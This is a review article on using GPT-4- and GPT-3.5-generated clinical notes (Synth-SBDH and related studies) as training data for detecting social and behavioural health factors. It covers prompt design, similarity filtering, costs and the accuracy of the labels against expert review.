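# GPT-4-Generated Clinical Notes as Training Data for Finding Social and Behavioural Factors in Health Records: Methods, Quality and Bias

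## Social factors in medical notes and the shortage of labelled examples

Social and behavioural determinants of health (SBDH) are the living conditions and habits that affect a person's health. Social determinants, which the World Health Organization defines as "the conditions in which people are born, grow, live, work and age", include housing, work, income, schooling and contact with other people. Behavioural determinants include smoking, drinking, drug use, diet and exercise. Hospitals need to know about these factors because a patient without transport may miss treatment, and a patient with no home to go to needs a social worker before discharge. Doctors and nurses record them in their notes, usually in a phrase or two within a longer text. There are millions of notes, too many to reread by hand, so researchers train software to find these phrases.

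The software learns from labelled examples, which are notes in which someone has already marked the social factors. Few such examples exist, so several groups have tried adding synthetic notes, short texts that a large language model writes in imitation of a patient's record. They then train a smaller program, the extraction model, on these texts. Three studies provide most of the evidence on how well this works. Mitra, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synth-SBDH*, built a dataset of 8,767 short notes for which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the text, the labels and a reason for each label. Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, used the older GPT-3.5 to write single sentences about six social factors and added these sentences to real training data. Gabriel, Litake and colleagues (2024), in *On the development and validation of large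 language model-based classifiers*, also used GPT-3.5, and inserted its sentences about homelessness, food insecurity and domestic violence into existing patient notes.

### Coded fields and free text

An electronic health record has a coded part, with diagnoses, drugs and test results from fixed lists, and a free-text part, which clinicians type. ICD-10, the international list of diagnoses, includes a group of "Z-codes" for social circumstances such as homelessness, but somebody has to enter them. Mitra, Pradhan and colleagues (2023) note in *Associations Between Natural Language Processing–Enriched Social Determinants of Health and Suicide Death* that coded data are often used for billing, where social detail matters little. A nurse who has typed "staying with a cousin since the eviction" in the notes has little reason to look up a code as well.

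Guevara and colleagues compared diagnostic codes with text models for 48 cancer patients in Boston whose notes contained an adverse social factor, as judged by human readers. The codes identified one patient (2.0%) and the models 45 (93.8%). The comparison favours text somewhat, because patients were selected from their notes, which excluded anyone with a code but no mention in the notes. Mitra and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in a study of US veterans by pooling both sources. Of 12,691 veterans with a social problem in either source, coded data identified 32% and text extraction 86%. This study has a different bias, because false positives from the text model also counted as finds. The gap is narrower than in Boston but still wide. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* (Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues, 2025) also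 reports a wide gap, with at least one social factor found for 95.8% of patients by a text model and for 2.8% by ICD-10 codes.

Keyword search avoids the need for labelled examples, but it works badly. Hatef, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Availability of Data on Social and Behavioral Determinants*, checked by hand 100 notes in which the word "homeless" appeared 130 times, and found a true positive mention in only 64 of the notes. Ahsan, Ohnuki and colleagues (2021), in *MIMIC-SBDH*, list common sources of error: negation ("denies"), habits that belong to a relative ("his son is an alcoholic"), habits the patient gave up years ago, and misspellings ("hoemless"). A model can learn to handle these if it has enough examples of each.

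### What an annotated note contains

An invented line from a record reads, "Retired driver, smoked until 2015, now staying at a shelter, denies alcohol." An annotator using the Synth-SBDH format might mark it as follows.

| Text span | Category | Presence | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoked until 2015 | Substance abuse | yes | history |
| staying at a shelter | Housing insecurity | yes | current |
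| alcohol | Substance abuse | no | current |

Each row is one annotation. The text span gives the exact words that justify it, presence records whether the factor applies, and period records whether the factor is current or past. Annotations with presence "no", like the third row, can help a model learn that "denies alcohol" does not describe a drinker. Synth-SBDH also includes a rationale with every annotation, a sentence explaining why the label fits the span.

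Researchers use such data for two extraction tasks. In multi-label classification, the model reads a passage and lists the categories that apply, such as housing insecurity and substance abuse. In named entity recognition, the model must also mark the words that indicate each category. This is harder, especially under exact matching, where "at a shelter" counts as an error if the annotator marked "staying at a shelter". But the marked words show a clinician what led to the label, so the clinician can judge whether the model misread them.

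The length of the passage varies between studies. Guevara and colleagues classified single sentences, Gabriel and colleagues classified notes of up to about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Mitra and colleagues worked with excerpts of a few dozen words. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### Two datasets of real notes

Synth-SBDH has to prove its worth on text by clinicians about actual patients, and Mitra and colleagues used two labelled collections for this.

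MIMIC-SBDH comes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, with names and other identifiers removed. Ahsan and colleagues took the "social history" sections, which average about 35 words, from 7,025 discharge summaries. Two annotators labelled each section for social support, work, education, housing, alcohol, tobacco and drugs, and a senior physician settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement on a subset of 1,000 summaries was high (a kappa of 0.898, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The collection is badly unbalanced, with 4,357 patients who have housing and 63 who don't.

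For their experiments, Mitra and colleagues merged these labels into four yes-or-no categories: substance abuse, housing insecurity, financial insecurity, and isolation or loss of relationship. Ahsan and colleagues had counted retired patients as unemployed, and the merger turned unemployment into financial insecurity, so retired patients count as financially insecure. Only current use of alcohol, tobacco or drugs counts as substance abuse. The retired driver above would therefore be labelled with financial insecurity and housing insecurity in this version of MIMIC-SBDH, but the same line in Synth-SBDH, converted for the same task, would be labelled with housing insecurity and substance abuse. A model trained first on the synthetic notes and then on MIMIC-SBDH is therefore trained on partly conflicting labels.

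The original labels were also least reliable for housing. In *MIMIC-III-Ext-SBDH*, Gu, He and Yang (2026) published a corrected edition with 31 changed labels, 30 of them for housing. This is a small number among 7,025 summaries, but it may be significant for the 63 homeless patients, depending on how many of the changes involved them.

VA-SBDH, the second collection, contains 20,570 examples with 46,703 annotations in 12 categories, all from US Veterans Health Administration records. It is a subset of the data that three trained annotators labelled for the 2023 suicide study, which used 4,646 notes from 1,393 veterans who had since died. The annotators marked exact spans, so the collection supports both tasks, whereas Mitra and colleagues used MIMIC-SBDH only for classification. Rare categories are also better represented in VA-SBDH. Food insecurity, the rarest, has 198 annotations in the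 training portion, while the training portion of MIMIC-SBDH has 41 homeless patients.

### Why so few labelled notes circulate

VA-SBDH is private, and outsiders need approval from the research office of the Department of Veterans Affairs to see it. MIMIC-SBDH is easier to obtain, but its notes are available only to credentialed users who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. The same restrictions apply to products that researchers build from the notes. Rajkomar, Loreaux and Chen (2023), in *SDOH-NLI*, attribute the lack of good public datasets largely to privacy and regulatory limits on real patient data. In *Annotation dataset of social determinants of health from MIMIC-III Clinical Care Database*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) could publish only the 200 of their 1,200 labelled notes that came from MIMIC-III. The other 1,000, from their own hospitals, contained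 protected health information.

As a result, collections often draw on the same hospital. Mitra and colleagues compare five earlier collections of human-written notes, and three of them come wholly or partly from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital. Models trained on these collections learn the abbreviations and habits of a few of its wards.

Notes rarely mention social factors, which makes the shortage worse because annotators must read a lot of text to find a few useful lines. In the training notes of Guevara and colleagues, 20 of 29,869 sentences (about one in 1,500) mentioned a housing problem. Small labelled datasets remain common. For example, *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a validation set of 226 text segments from 171 patients.

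Instead of training a model, a hospital could have a large model read its notes directly. Guevara and colleagues could not test this on real notes because they were not allowed to send protected information to ChatGPT. This is now less of an obstacle, as Gu and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MIMIC-III notes inside their medical centre's private cloud service. Mitra and colleagues had another reason to choose small models, since remote clinics often have little computing power.

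### What the labels cost

Mitra and colleagues estimate that VA-SBDH cost about $413,000, or $8.84 per annotation, and took over two and a half years. Generating Synth-SBDH took a few days and cost about $90, or $0.006 per annotation.

The $413,000 excludes annotator training, server hosting and technical support, and the $90 covers only generation, not the experts' pay. Two experienced annotators, paid $40 an hour, wrote the 45 labelled seed examples that GPT-4 imitates and later reviewed every label in the test portion. The review covered 2,906 annotations. Assuming each expert spent one minute per annotation, which is probably optimistic, the review would have taken about 97 hours of their combined time and cost about $3,900, over forty times the cost of generation.

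The two prices also cover different amounts of human work. People labelled all of VA-SBDH, while experts checked only a fifth of Synth-SBDH and none of its training set. Synth-SBDH also relies on the veterans' notes for its category definitions and seed examples. Even so, its price of several thousand dollars is far below the $413,000 for VA-SBDH, and a hospital could generate ten times as many synthetic notes for hundreds of dollars more, as long as it did not ask experts to review them all.

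### Measures of accuracy

Precision is the share of a model's labels that are correct. Recall is the share of the true labels that the model finds. The F-score, or F1, is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Some studies give it as a fraction and others as a percentage.

There are two ways to average F-scores across several categories. Micro-F pools all labels and computes one F-score from the totals, so every label counts equally. Macro-F computes an F-score for each category and takes the mean, so every category counts equally, however rare. If a test set has 500 cases of substance abuse and 20 of housing insecurity, a model that never predicts housing insecurity can still have a high micro-F, but its score of zero for that category will pull down its macro-F.

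| Category | True cases | Found | False alarms | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Housing insecurity | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

In total, the model finds 450 cases, misses 70 and raises 50 false alarms. Precision is 450/500 and recall is 450/520, which gives a micro-F of 0.88. Macro-F is the mean of 0.90 and 0.00, or 0.45. The micro-F is high even though the model finds none of the homeless patients.

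Macro-F exposes this failure, but a few cases can change the score substantially. The MIMIC-SBDH test set has 18 patients with housing insecurity. If a model finds one of them instead of none, with no false positives, its F-score for that category rises from 0 to 0.11 and its macro-F over the four categories rises by almost 0.03. Guevara and colleagues' main test set has only four housing sentences among 10,860.

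Gabriel and colleagues also report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the model tends to score negative cases higher. Suppose two homeless patients score 0.8 and 0.4, and three housed patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a homeless patient with a housed one, and the homeless patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model identifies one homeless patient, misses the other and wrongly flags one housed patient, so the F-score is 0.50.

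The AUC also does not depend on how rare a factor is. In each of Gabriel and colleagues' hospital test sets, 50 of 2,000 patients had the factor being studied. A model that flagged 40 of those 50 and one in ten of the other 1,950 would have a fairly good AUC. But 195 of the patients it flagged, about five in every six, would not have the factor.

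## How GPT-4 is prompted to write notes with labels

A large language model continues a piece of text, called the prompt, one word or part of a word at a time. To build Synth-SBDH, Mitra and colleagues sent GPT-4 hundreds of prompts, each containing definitions of the social factors, ten labelled examples and a request for 20 new ones. An automatic filter then removed malformed and repetitive notes. Nobody edited the training notes afterwards, so the experts influenced them almost entirely through the definitions and examples in the prompts.

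### The fifteen categories

Mitra and colleagues chose 15 categories from expert opinion and a literature review. Ten are social: food, job, housing and financial insecurity, social isolation, physical isolation, loss of relationship, barriers to care, violence, and legal problems. Three are behavioural: substance abuse, psychiatric symptoms or disorders, and patient disability. The other two, pain and transitions of care (admission, discharge, a change of medication), are not SBDH, but the experts included them because they often occur alongside social problems.

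The prompt briefly defines each category, and some of the definitions differ from everyday usage. Violence covers perpetrators as well as victims, and includes weapons, combat and racism. Substance abuse includes alcohol and tobacco but excludes marijuana, so a hospital that wanted to find marijuana use would have to change the definition and generate new notes. The definition of financial insecurity comes from economics and describes anxiety about possible economic setbacks, but the sample phrases, such as "poor" and "low income", describe a lack of money.

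Some categories also overlap. A patient who cannot afford the rent could fall under housing insecurity or financial insecurity, and the definitions do not always make clear which applies. In those cases, GPT-4 has to infer the boundary from the examples.

### The seed examples

The experts' 45 seed examples include three for each category. The prompt describes them as collected from clinical notes, but Mitra and colleagues say in the paper that the experts wrote them in the style of Veterans Health Administration notes. Twenty of the examples refer to the patient as a veteran, and a few contain abbreviations that only the agency's staff would recognise.

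The seeds contain 105 annotations, a little over two each. Of these, 25 have presence "no" and 14 have period "history". For example, the experts marked both "rental" and "lives with father" in "Living situation - rental - lives with father" as housing insecurity with presence "no".

Each annotation has a rationale, and many rationales contain a general rule that is missing from the definitions. According to one, VASH is subsidised housing for veterans, so any patient who receives it has housing insecurity. According to another, any mention of relationship counselling counts as a loss of relationship. These rules resemble the guidelines that a hospital would give human annotators, but they are scattered over 45 examples, and no single prompt includes them all.

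The rules also conflict in places. In one seed, the experts marked rent that is "paid and up to date" as an absence of financial insecurity. In another, they marked "non-payment of rent" as housing insecurity. Both choices are defensible, but together they make the category for rent depend on whether the patient has paid. The experts also labelled a bedbound patient as physically isolated in two seeds, but in a third, about a patient who has not moved from bed because of hip pain, they labelled only disability and pain. GPT-4 could therefore follow the seeds closely and still label similar notes differently.

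### The prompt

The prompt begins with a paragraph on what social and behavioural determinants are. The 15 definitions follow, then an explanation of the fields in an example, ten seeds, the requirements for new examples, and the output format. Mitra and colleagues set three requirements:

- Each example must have at least one mention of a factor from the 15 categories.
- It must imitate a snippet from a patient's record and have no more than three sentences.
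- The examples must vary as much as possible in wording and meaning, and must not all start the same way.

Every example had to mention a social factor, so GPT-4 was not asked to write notes without one, although such passages make up most of a real record. An example can record that a factor is absent, as in "denies alcohol", but a line about a blood test would not qualify.

For each call, the researchers drew ten of the 45 seeds at random, so each seed appears in about 22% of the prompts. With ten seeds, at least five of the 15 categories have no seed of their own in any prompt. The chance that a particular category has none is (35 × 34 × 33) / (45 × 44 × 43), or 46%. Most seeds have several annotations, so those written for other categories sometimes include an example of the missing category, but in many calls GPT-4 had only the definition. The rule about VASH was absent from more than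 three-quarters of the prompts.

GPT-4 produced 14,244 examples, which at 20 per call is a little over 700 calls. The request for variety can reduce repetition only within a call, because GPT-4 has access to the examples it has already written in that reply but not to its replies to earlier prompts.

In the seeds, a double vertical line separates the items in each field, so a reader has to count to match each text span with its category. Instead, GPT-4 had to write its new examples in JSON, a text format in which every value has a name. Each annotation is a separate block with its own text span, reasoning, category, presence and period, which makes it clear what belongs together and lets a program read the result.

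The order of the fields also matters because a language model writes from left to right. GPT-4 writes the note first, then the text span, then the reasoning, and finally the category, presence and period. It can therefore use the reasoning when it chooses the category, whereas reasoning written after the category could only justify a choice already made.

### One seed and one generated note

One seed is, "He was provided with a food box and two bus tickets." One example GPT-4 generated is, "Patient was a victim of domestic violence and currently lives in a shelter." The table shows the annotations for both, with shortened rationales.

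| Note | Text span | Rationale | Category | Presence | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | provided with a food box | A food box indicates a current lack of food | Food insecurity | yes | current |
| Seed | two bus tickets | The tickets suggest a problem with transport | Barriers to care | yes | current |
| Generated | victim of domestic violence | The patient suffered violence in the past | Violence | yes | history |
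| Generated | currently lives in a shelter | Living in a shelter suggests insecure housing | Housing insecurity | yes | current |

The seed doesn't state that the patient is hungry or has no car, so a reader has to infer this from the food boxes and bus tickets that a social worker hands out. The generated note is more direct, since the word "violence" appears both in the text and in the category name. The period field distinguishes the two annotations well, marking the violence as past and the stay in the shelter as current.

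Comparing the note with a different seed shows how much of the labelling was left to GPT-4. In that seed, a woman's partner has assaulted her and she needs somewhere to stay. The experts labelled it with violence and housing insecurity, but also with loss of relationship, because they judged that the assault had damaged the relationship. GPT-4 did not add this last label to its own note about domestic violence. The prompt may not have included that seed, or GPT-4 may not have applied the rule from it. An extraction model trained on the note would learn that domestic violence does not imply a lost relationship, contrary to what the experts intended.

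Generated examples have about 1.6 annotations on average, compared with about 2.3 for the seeds. GPT-4 may have written simpler notes or left some factors unmarked.

### Removing repeated notes

The 14,244 generated examples had 22,459 annotations. Mitra and colleagues removed 690 examples (4.8%) that did not have the required format, then 4,787 (33.6%) that were too similar to others, which left 8,767 examples with 14,342 annotations. The percentages in the paper are slightly lower, apparently because they divided by the final number of annotations, 14,342, instead of 14,244.

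A third of the output was therefore repetitive, despite the request for variety and the changing seeds. There are about 3.2 billion ways to draw ten seeds from 45, so hardly any two prompts were the same. Changing the examples was evidently not enough to make GPT-4 write different notes.

To measure similarity, the researchers used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest common subsequence of two texts. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though other words may stand in between. If the subsequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, then L/m is the share of one text that the other matches, and L/n is the reverse. In its usual form, ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of the two shares, the same average as in the F-score:

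ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. Take three invented notes of eight words each:

- A: "Patient lost his job and cannot pay rent."
- B: "Patient lost her job and cannot pay bills."
- C: "After losing his job, patient cannot pay rent."

A and B share the six-word subsequence "patient lost job and cannot pay", so their score is 12/16, or 0.75. This is above the 0.7 threshold, so the filter would drop whichever came later. A and C share only five words, "his job cannot pay rent", because "patient" is in a different position. Their score is 10/16, or about 0.63, so the filter would keep both. Yet C means almost the same as A, while B leaves open whether the patient can pay the rent.

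ROUGE-L thus measures overlap in wording rather than meaning. The filter can also remove useful examples. "The patient denies using alcohol" and "The patient reports using alcohol" share four of five words and score 0.8, although the first needs presence "no" and the second "yes". Such pairs are valuable for training because the label depends on a single word, but the filter would keep only one sentence from each pair.

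The average note in Synth-SBDH has 13.7 words. If two 14-word notes share ten or more words in the same order, the filter removes the later one, so two notes that share nine can both stay in the dataset.

In an earlier version of their paper, Mitra and colleagues explain that an example enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every note already there, so one close match is enough to exclude it. Their published description is ambiguous. In it, they write that they excluded an example if it scored 0.7 or higher "with all the previous examples in the pool". Taken literally, this means that the filter removed an example only if it resembled every earlier note. That would almost never happen in a pool with notes on 15 different subjects, so the filter could not have removed 4,787 examples. They took the method from Self-Instruct, a 2022 procedure in which a language model generates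 its own training instructions.

Under this rule, the filter becomes stricter as the pool grows, because each new note must differ from every note already in it, and by the end there were thousands. Generating ten times as many notes with the same prompt would therefore yield less than ten times as many usable ones, and each would cost more. At about one cent per note, the increase would be easily affordable. The more serious limit is that GPT-4 might run out of new things to write from the same 45 seeds and 15 definitions.

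Finally, the researchers randomly split the 8,767 examples into 6,136 for training, 1,755 for the test set that the experts reviewed, and the rest for tuning. The tuning set should have 876 examples, but the paper gives 836, probably a misprint.

### Writing text for a label or labelling existing text

*Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2023) compares two alternatives to asking for notes and labels together, in a study of signs of Alzheimer's disease. In the "data-to-label" method, the model labels real sentences from a public collection of records. In "label-to-data", it receives the definition of a label and writes sentences to fit. The researchers named the resulting datasets silver and bronze, ranking them below expert-annotated gold data. *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators* (2023) also distinguishes between using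 a model as a labeller and using it as a generator, but for language tasks in general.

A model that labels real text may choose the wrong label, although the text itself is authentic. If the model is instead given a label and asked to write matching text, an error occurs when the text does not express that label. For example, a request for a sentence about poor housing might produce one about a patient who has just moved into a pleasant flat.

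Labelling existing text and writing new text also differ in how well they supply rare factors. Housing problems, for example, are so rare in the training notes of Guevara and colleagues that a model would have to read about 150,000 sentences to find 100 examples, but it could write 100 new ones on request. However, labelling existing text preserves the real frequency of each factor. It also keeps the ordinary lines between mentions, which an extraction model has to learn to ignore.

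Synth-SBDH is a mixture of both. GPT-4 first wrote a note and then labelled it. The researchers did not tell it which category to write about, as they would in label-to-data, and they gave it no existing text to label. As a result, the note may be unrealistic, and the label may not fit the note. The prompt set no quotas, so GPT-4 also determined how often each category appeared.

### Two rounds of sentences

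Guevara and colleagues used a label-to-data method with GPT-3.5. They wrote a separate prompt for each type of label and requested 100 sentences per type. In the first round, the prompts included sample sentences from their annotation guidelines. In the second, they replaced these with GPT-3.5's sentences from the first round, hoping to get more varied language. The prompts contained no real patient data.

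The full synthetic set had 1,800 sentences, which matches two rounds of 100 sentences for each of nine label types. These were probably the six adverse factors plus the favourable versions of employment, relationship and social support. The researchers gave each sentence the label used in its prompt and did not check the training sentences by hand, because they wanted to find out whether the method worked without human annotation.

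With this design, the researchers control how many examples each category has. The two rounds added 200 sentences about housing to the 20 real ones. The second round also makes the process less dependent on the few sentences in the guidelines. But errors can accumulate, because GPT-3.5 imitates its own output. A stilted or mislabelled sentence from the first round may lead to several more in the second.

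Guevara and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 could not write good sentences that mentioned no social factor. This hardly mattered for their training, because they had almost 29,000 real ones. A hospital without labelled notes of its own would have no such supply. Synth-SBDH does not fill this gap, because every note in it had to mention a factor.

### Sentences inserted into existing notes

Gabriel and colleagues avoided the problem by using whole existing notes. They started with 790 notes from i2b2, a collection of records without names that other researchers had prepared for a study of heart disease. For each of three factors, GPT-3.5 wrote 100 sentences affirming it and 100 denying it. Gabriel's team inserted one affirming sentence into each of 100 notes and labelled those notes 1. They inserted denials into 40 other notes and labelled these 0, along with the 650 unchanged notes. They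 also read the notes to check that the patients were not actually homeless.

In this method, the researchers label each note by whether they inserted a sentence about homelessness, so nobody has to read several hundred words to decide whether the note describes a homeless patient. They also control how common the factor is, at 100 of 790 notes (12.7%). The model trains on real medical text around the sentence, including drug names, test results and abbreviations that a language model might not reproduce well.

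The inserted sentences are the weak point. One of the denials reads, "The absence of homelessness issues allows the patient to access consistent healthcare services", where a nurse would be more likely to write "lives with wife". One of the affirming sentences describes illnesses "commonly observed among individuals lacking stable housing", which only implies that the patient is homeless. GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences without seeing the notes, so they may also contradict the surrounding text, for example if a note later mentions the patient's house. A classifier could learn to recognise sentences that look out of place, which might help explain its perfect scores on synthetic test notes.

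The method also affects who can use the data. Anyone can download Synth-SBDH, but other researchers have to request access to the i2b2 notes underlying Gabriel and colleagues' sentences.

### Labels from real patients

Another option is to take the labels from real records and have the model write only the text. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes MIMIC-III, offers 9,606 hospital discharge summaries that Falis and colleagues generated this way with GPT-3.5. For each summary, they gave the model the descriptions of a combination of diagnostic codes from a real patient's summary. If homelessness and alcohol dependence often occur together in the real codes, they therefore also do so in the synthetic summaries, whereas in Synth-SBDH such patterns depend on which factors GPT-4 tends to combine. Although the summaries are synthetic, only credentialed users can access them.

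*Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* applies a similar idea to Spanish. The researchers started with notes from a psychiatric hospital in Colombia, annotated for 109 psychiatric concepts. They kept the annotations, generated new text for them, and fine-tuned an open-source model on the result so that they could share the model without exposing patients. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Phenotype Extraction from Electronic Health Records*, an earlier account of the work, reports that this model reached a macro-F of 0.79, comparable to models trained on the real notes. Because the method requires a labelled collection, it helps a hospital share what it has but does little for one that has no labels.

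The table compares the designs.

| Design | What the researchers fix | What they leave to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | Definitions, seeds, maximum length, fields | Text, labels, frequency of each category |
| Guevara and colleagues | Label and number of sentences for each | Text, and the examples for the second round |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Label, frequency, surrounding note | The inserted sentence |
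| Li, Wang and Yu, data-to-label | Real text | Labels |
| Li, Wang and Yu, label-to-data | Label and its definition | Text |
| *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* | Annotations from real notes | Text |

Mitra and colleagues leave the most to GPT-4, so their method takes little human work to label 15 categories with exact text spans. Inserting sentences gives a reliable label for a whole note, but it requires repeating the procedure for each factor, and the labels do not distinguish current from past problems. For a hospital that needs to find only one rare factor, setting the label in advance seems better, because the hospital can request as many examples as it needs, including negated ones.

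### Repeating the work after GPT-4

Researchers can no longer use OpenAI's standard service to repeat the process that generated Synth-SBDH. Mitra and colleagues used GPT-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave its shutdown date as October 23, 2026, six months after the announcement. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI switched off the old GPT-4 versions that day. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a retired model, but few research groups are likely to pay for it just to check an existing dataset.

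OpenAI has also shut down the GPT-3.5 models. The version that Guevara and colleagues used ended in September 2024, according to a user's list in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. The last general version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same shutdown date as GPT-4-0613.

Mitra and colleagues published the notes, the prompt, all 45 seeds and their trained models, so other researchers can relabel the data or train new extraction models on it. However, researchers can no longer test which part of the prompt caused a particular feature of the notes. If a researcher doubled the number of negated seeds, ran the prompt on a current model and found more negation in the new notes, the cause could be either the seeds or the different model. The researcher could separate the two by also running the original prompt on the new model, but the result would apply only to that model, not to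 GPT-4.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids this problem because the downloaded file does not change. A hospital can also run it on its own computers and put real notes in the prompt. Guevara and colleagues could not do this with ChatGPT, but thought that real examples might improve the synthetic sentences. The model might copy details from a real note into a synthetic one, so the hospital would have to check the output before sharing it.

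Mitra and colleagues describe their procedure as very simple and suggest three refinements for future work. With self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and the researchers keep the most common answer. This could remove labels that GPT-4 assigned more or less by chance. With self-verification, the model checks its answer in a separate step, which could catch a text span that does not occur in the note or a factor it overlooked. In a multi-agent system, several models or copies of one model have different roles, such as writer and reviewer.

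All three would multiply the number of calls, but that number is very low to begin with. They are less likely to help where GPT-4 consistently misapplies a category, because a second copy with the same definitions would probably make the same mistake. A stricter test would have one model write a note for a given label, such as housing insecurity with presence "no", and a different model label the note without seeing the original label. Experts could then concentrate on the notes where the two labels differ.

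## How accurate the generated labels are

GPT-4 wrote both the notes and the labels in Synth-SBDH, so the labels had to be checked. Mitra and colleagues gave the 1,755 test notes to the two experts who had written the seeds. The experts kept correct labels, updated partly wrong ones, and discarded any that the note didn't support. They also added labels that GPT-4 had missed, and rated the rationales. When they disagreed, they met to reach agreement and revised their guidelines.

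| Action | Labels |
|---|---|
| Kept | 2,478 |
| Updated | 286 |
| Discarded | 142 |
| Added | 581 |

The final test set has 3,345 labels in 1,732 notes. The other 23 notes have no labels, although the prompt required every note to mention a social factor.

When a phrase such as "struggling to pay mortgage" fitted two categories, the guidelines let the experts accept whichever one GPT-4 had chosen. But the guidelines excluded dementia, sadness and worry from psychiatric symptoms, which the prompt's definition did not do. The experts could also mark the period as "unclear", while GPT-4 had to choose between "current" and "history". Some of the corrections therefore reflect gaps in the prompt, which a hospital could fix before generating its own notes.

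### What 71% agreement means

Mitra and colleagues report an agreement of 71.06% between GPT-4 and the experts. This is 2,478 kept labels divided by 3,487, the sum of all four rows in the table. The denominator includes the 581 labels that GPT-4 never wrote, so the figure combines wrong labels with missing ones. It is more useful to separate them:

- Of the 2,906 labels that GPT-4 wrote, the experts kept 85.3%.
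- Of the 3,345 labels in the final set, GPT-4 had missed 17.4%.

About 15% of GPT-4's labels needed correction or removal, and it missed one label for every five it wrote. Measured against the final set of labels, with only fully correct labels counted, GPT-4 has a precision of 85.3%, a recall of 74.1% and an F-score of 0.79.

The two experts agreed with each other on 77.80% of labels. GPT-4's agreement with their joint decision was 71.06%, which Mitra and colleagues consider not far below that. Both figures required an exact match on category, presence and period, but only a rough match on text span. The comparison probably makes GPT-4 look closer to the experts than it is. Each expert helped make the joint decision, so each would probably agree with it more often than with the other expert. The experts also started from GPT-4's labels instead of unmarked notes, and may have accepted some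 that they would not have written themselves.

Even so, 77.80% agreement is low for two people with at least four years' experience of labelling these factors. If they disagree on more than one label in five, some of the labels counted as GPT-4's errors must be matters of opinion.

### GPT-4's check of its own labels

Mitra and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check the labels one at a time. They repeated the 15 definitions in the prompt, gave a few sample annotations and asked for a "yes" or "no" on each label. The answer was "yes" for 90.78% of the labels.

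The prompt did not ask about missing labels, so the fair comparison is with the 85.3% of labels that the experts kept, which is about five points lower. If the check covered the same 2,906 labels, GPT-4 approved about 2,638 of them, 160 more than the experts kept. It must therefore have approved at least 160 of the 428 labels that the experts changed or discarded, and more if it also rejected some that the experts considered correct.

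The output format may have contributed. In the check, GPT-4 had to give its verdict before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the verdict as it could during generation.

Another possible cause is self-preference, the tendency of a language model to favour its own output when judging. This is hard to measure because a good model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference scores that stand for the answers' actual quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of answers of nearly equal quality to test 20 models. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judge compare answers on one aspect at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

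Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attribute most of models' apparent preference for their own answers to judges failing to identify the better answer on questions they got wrong themselves. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judges often chose that one too, which accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. A smaller bias remained in some models. On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being the better one, 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

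This explanation fits GPT-4's check well. A model that associates drug trafficking with drug abuse is likely to approve the drug abuse label whoever wrote it. The comparison is only approximate, however, because the judges in these experiments chose between two answers, while GPT-4 accepted or rejected a single label.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often leave an error uncorrected in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from outside. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across fourteen open models. This related weakness probably matters less in the check, because GPT-4 received each label in the prompt, like any outside text. It is more relevant to the original generation, when GPT-4 could have corrected a label later in the same reply.

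### Errors by category

Label quality varies widely between categories. The table combines GPT-4's label counts with the results of the expert review. The last column gives the added labels as a share of the final labels in each category.

| Category | Written by GPT-4 | Kept | Share kept | Added | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | 84 | 38 | 45% | 18 | 24% |
| Loss of relationship | 186 | 133 | 72% | 71 | 28% |
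| Patient disability | 187 | 134 | 72% | 16 | 10% |
| Substance abuse | 262 | 210 | 80% | 22 | 8% |
| Housing insecurity | 193 | 178 | 92% | 68 | 25% |
| Social isolation | 281 | 274 | 98% | 94 | 23% |
| Pain | 200 | 196 | 98% | 20 | 9% |

Physical isolation has the least accurate labels, with more than half changed or discarded by the experts. They seem to have moved many of these to social isolation. Excluding labels the experts added, social isolation has 309 labels after review, 28 more than GPT-4 wrote, and physical isolation has 66, 18 fewer. The errors may come partly from the seeds, which are inconsistent about bedbound patients.

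The experts updated 51 labels for loss of relationship, but the total hardly changed (187 against 186), so most of these corrections probably concerned the text span, presence or period. A divorce, for example, is hard to label as "history" or "current" because it is a past event with lasting effects. GPT-4 also missed more than a quarter of the final labels in this category.

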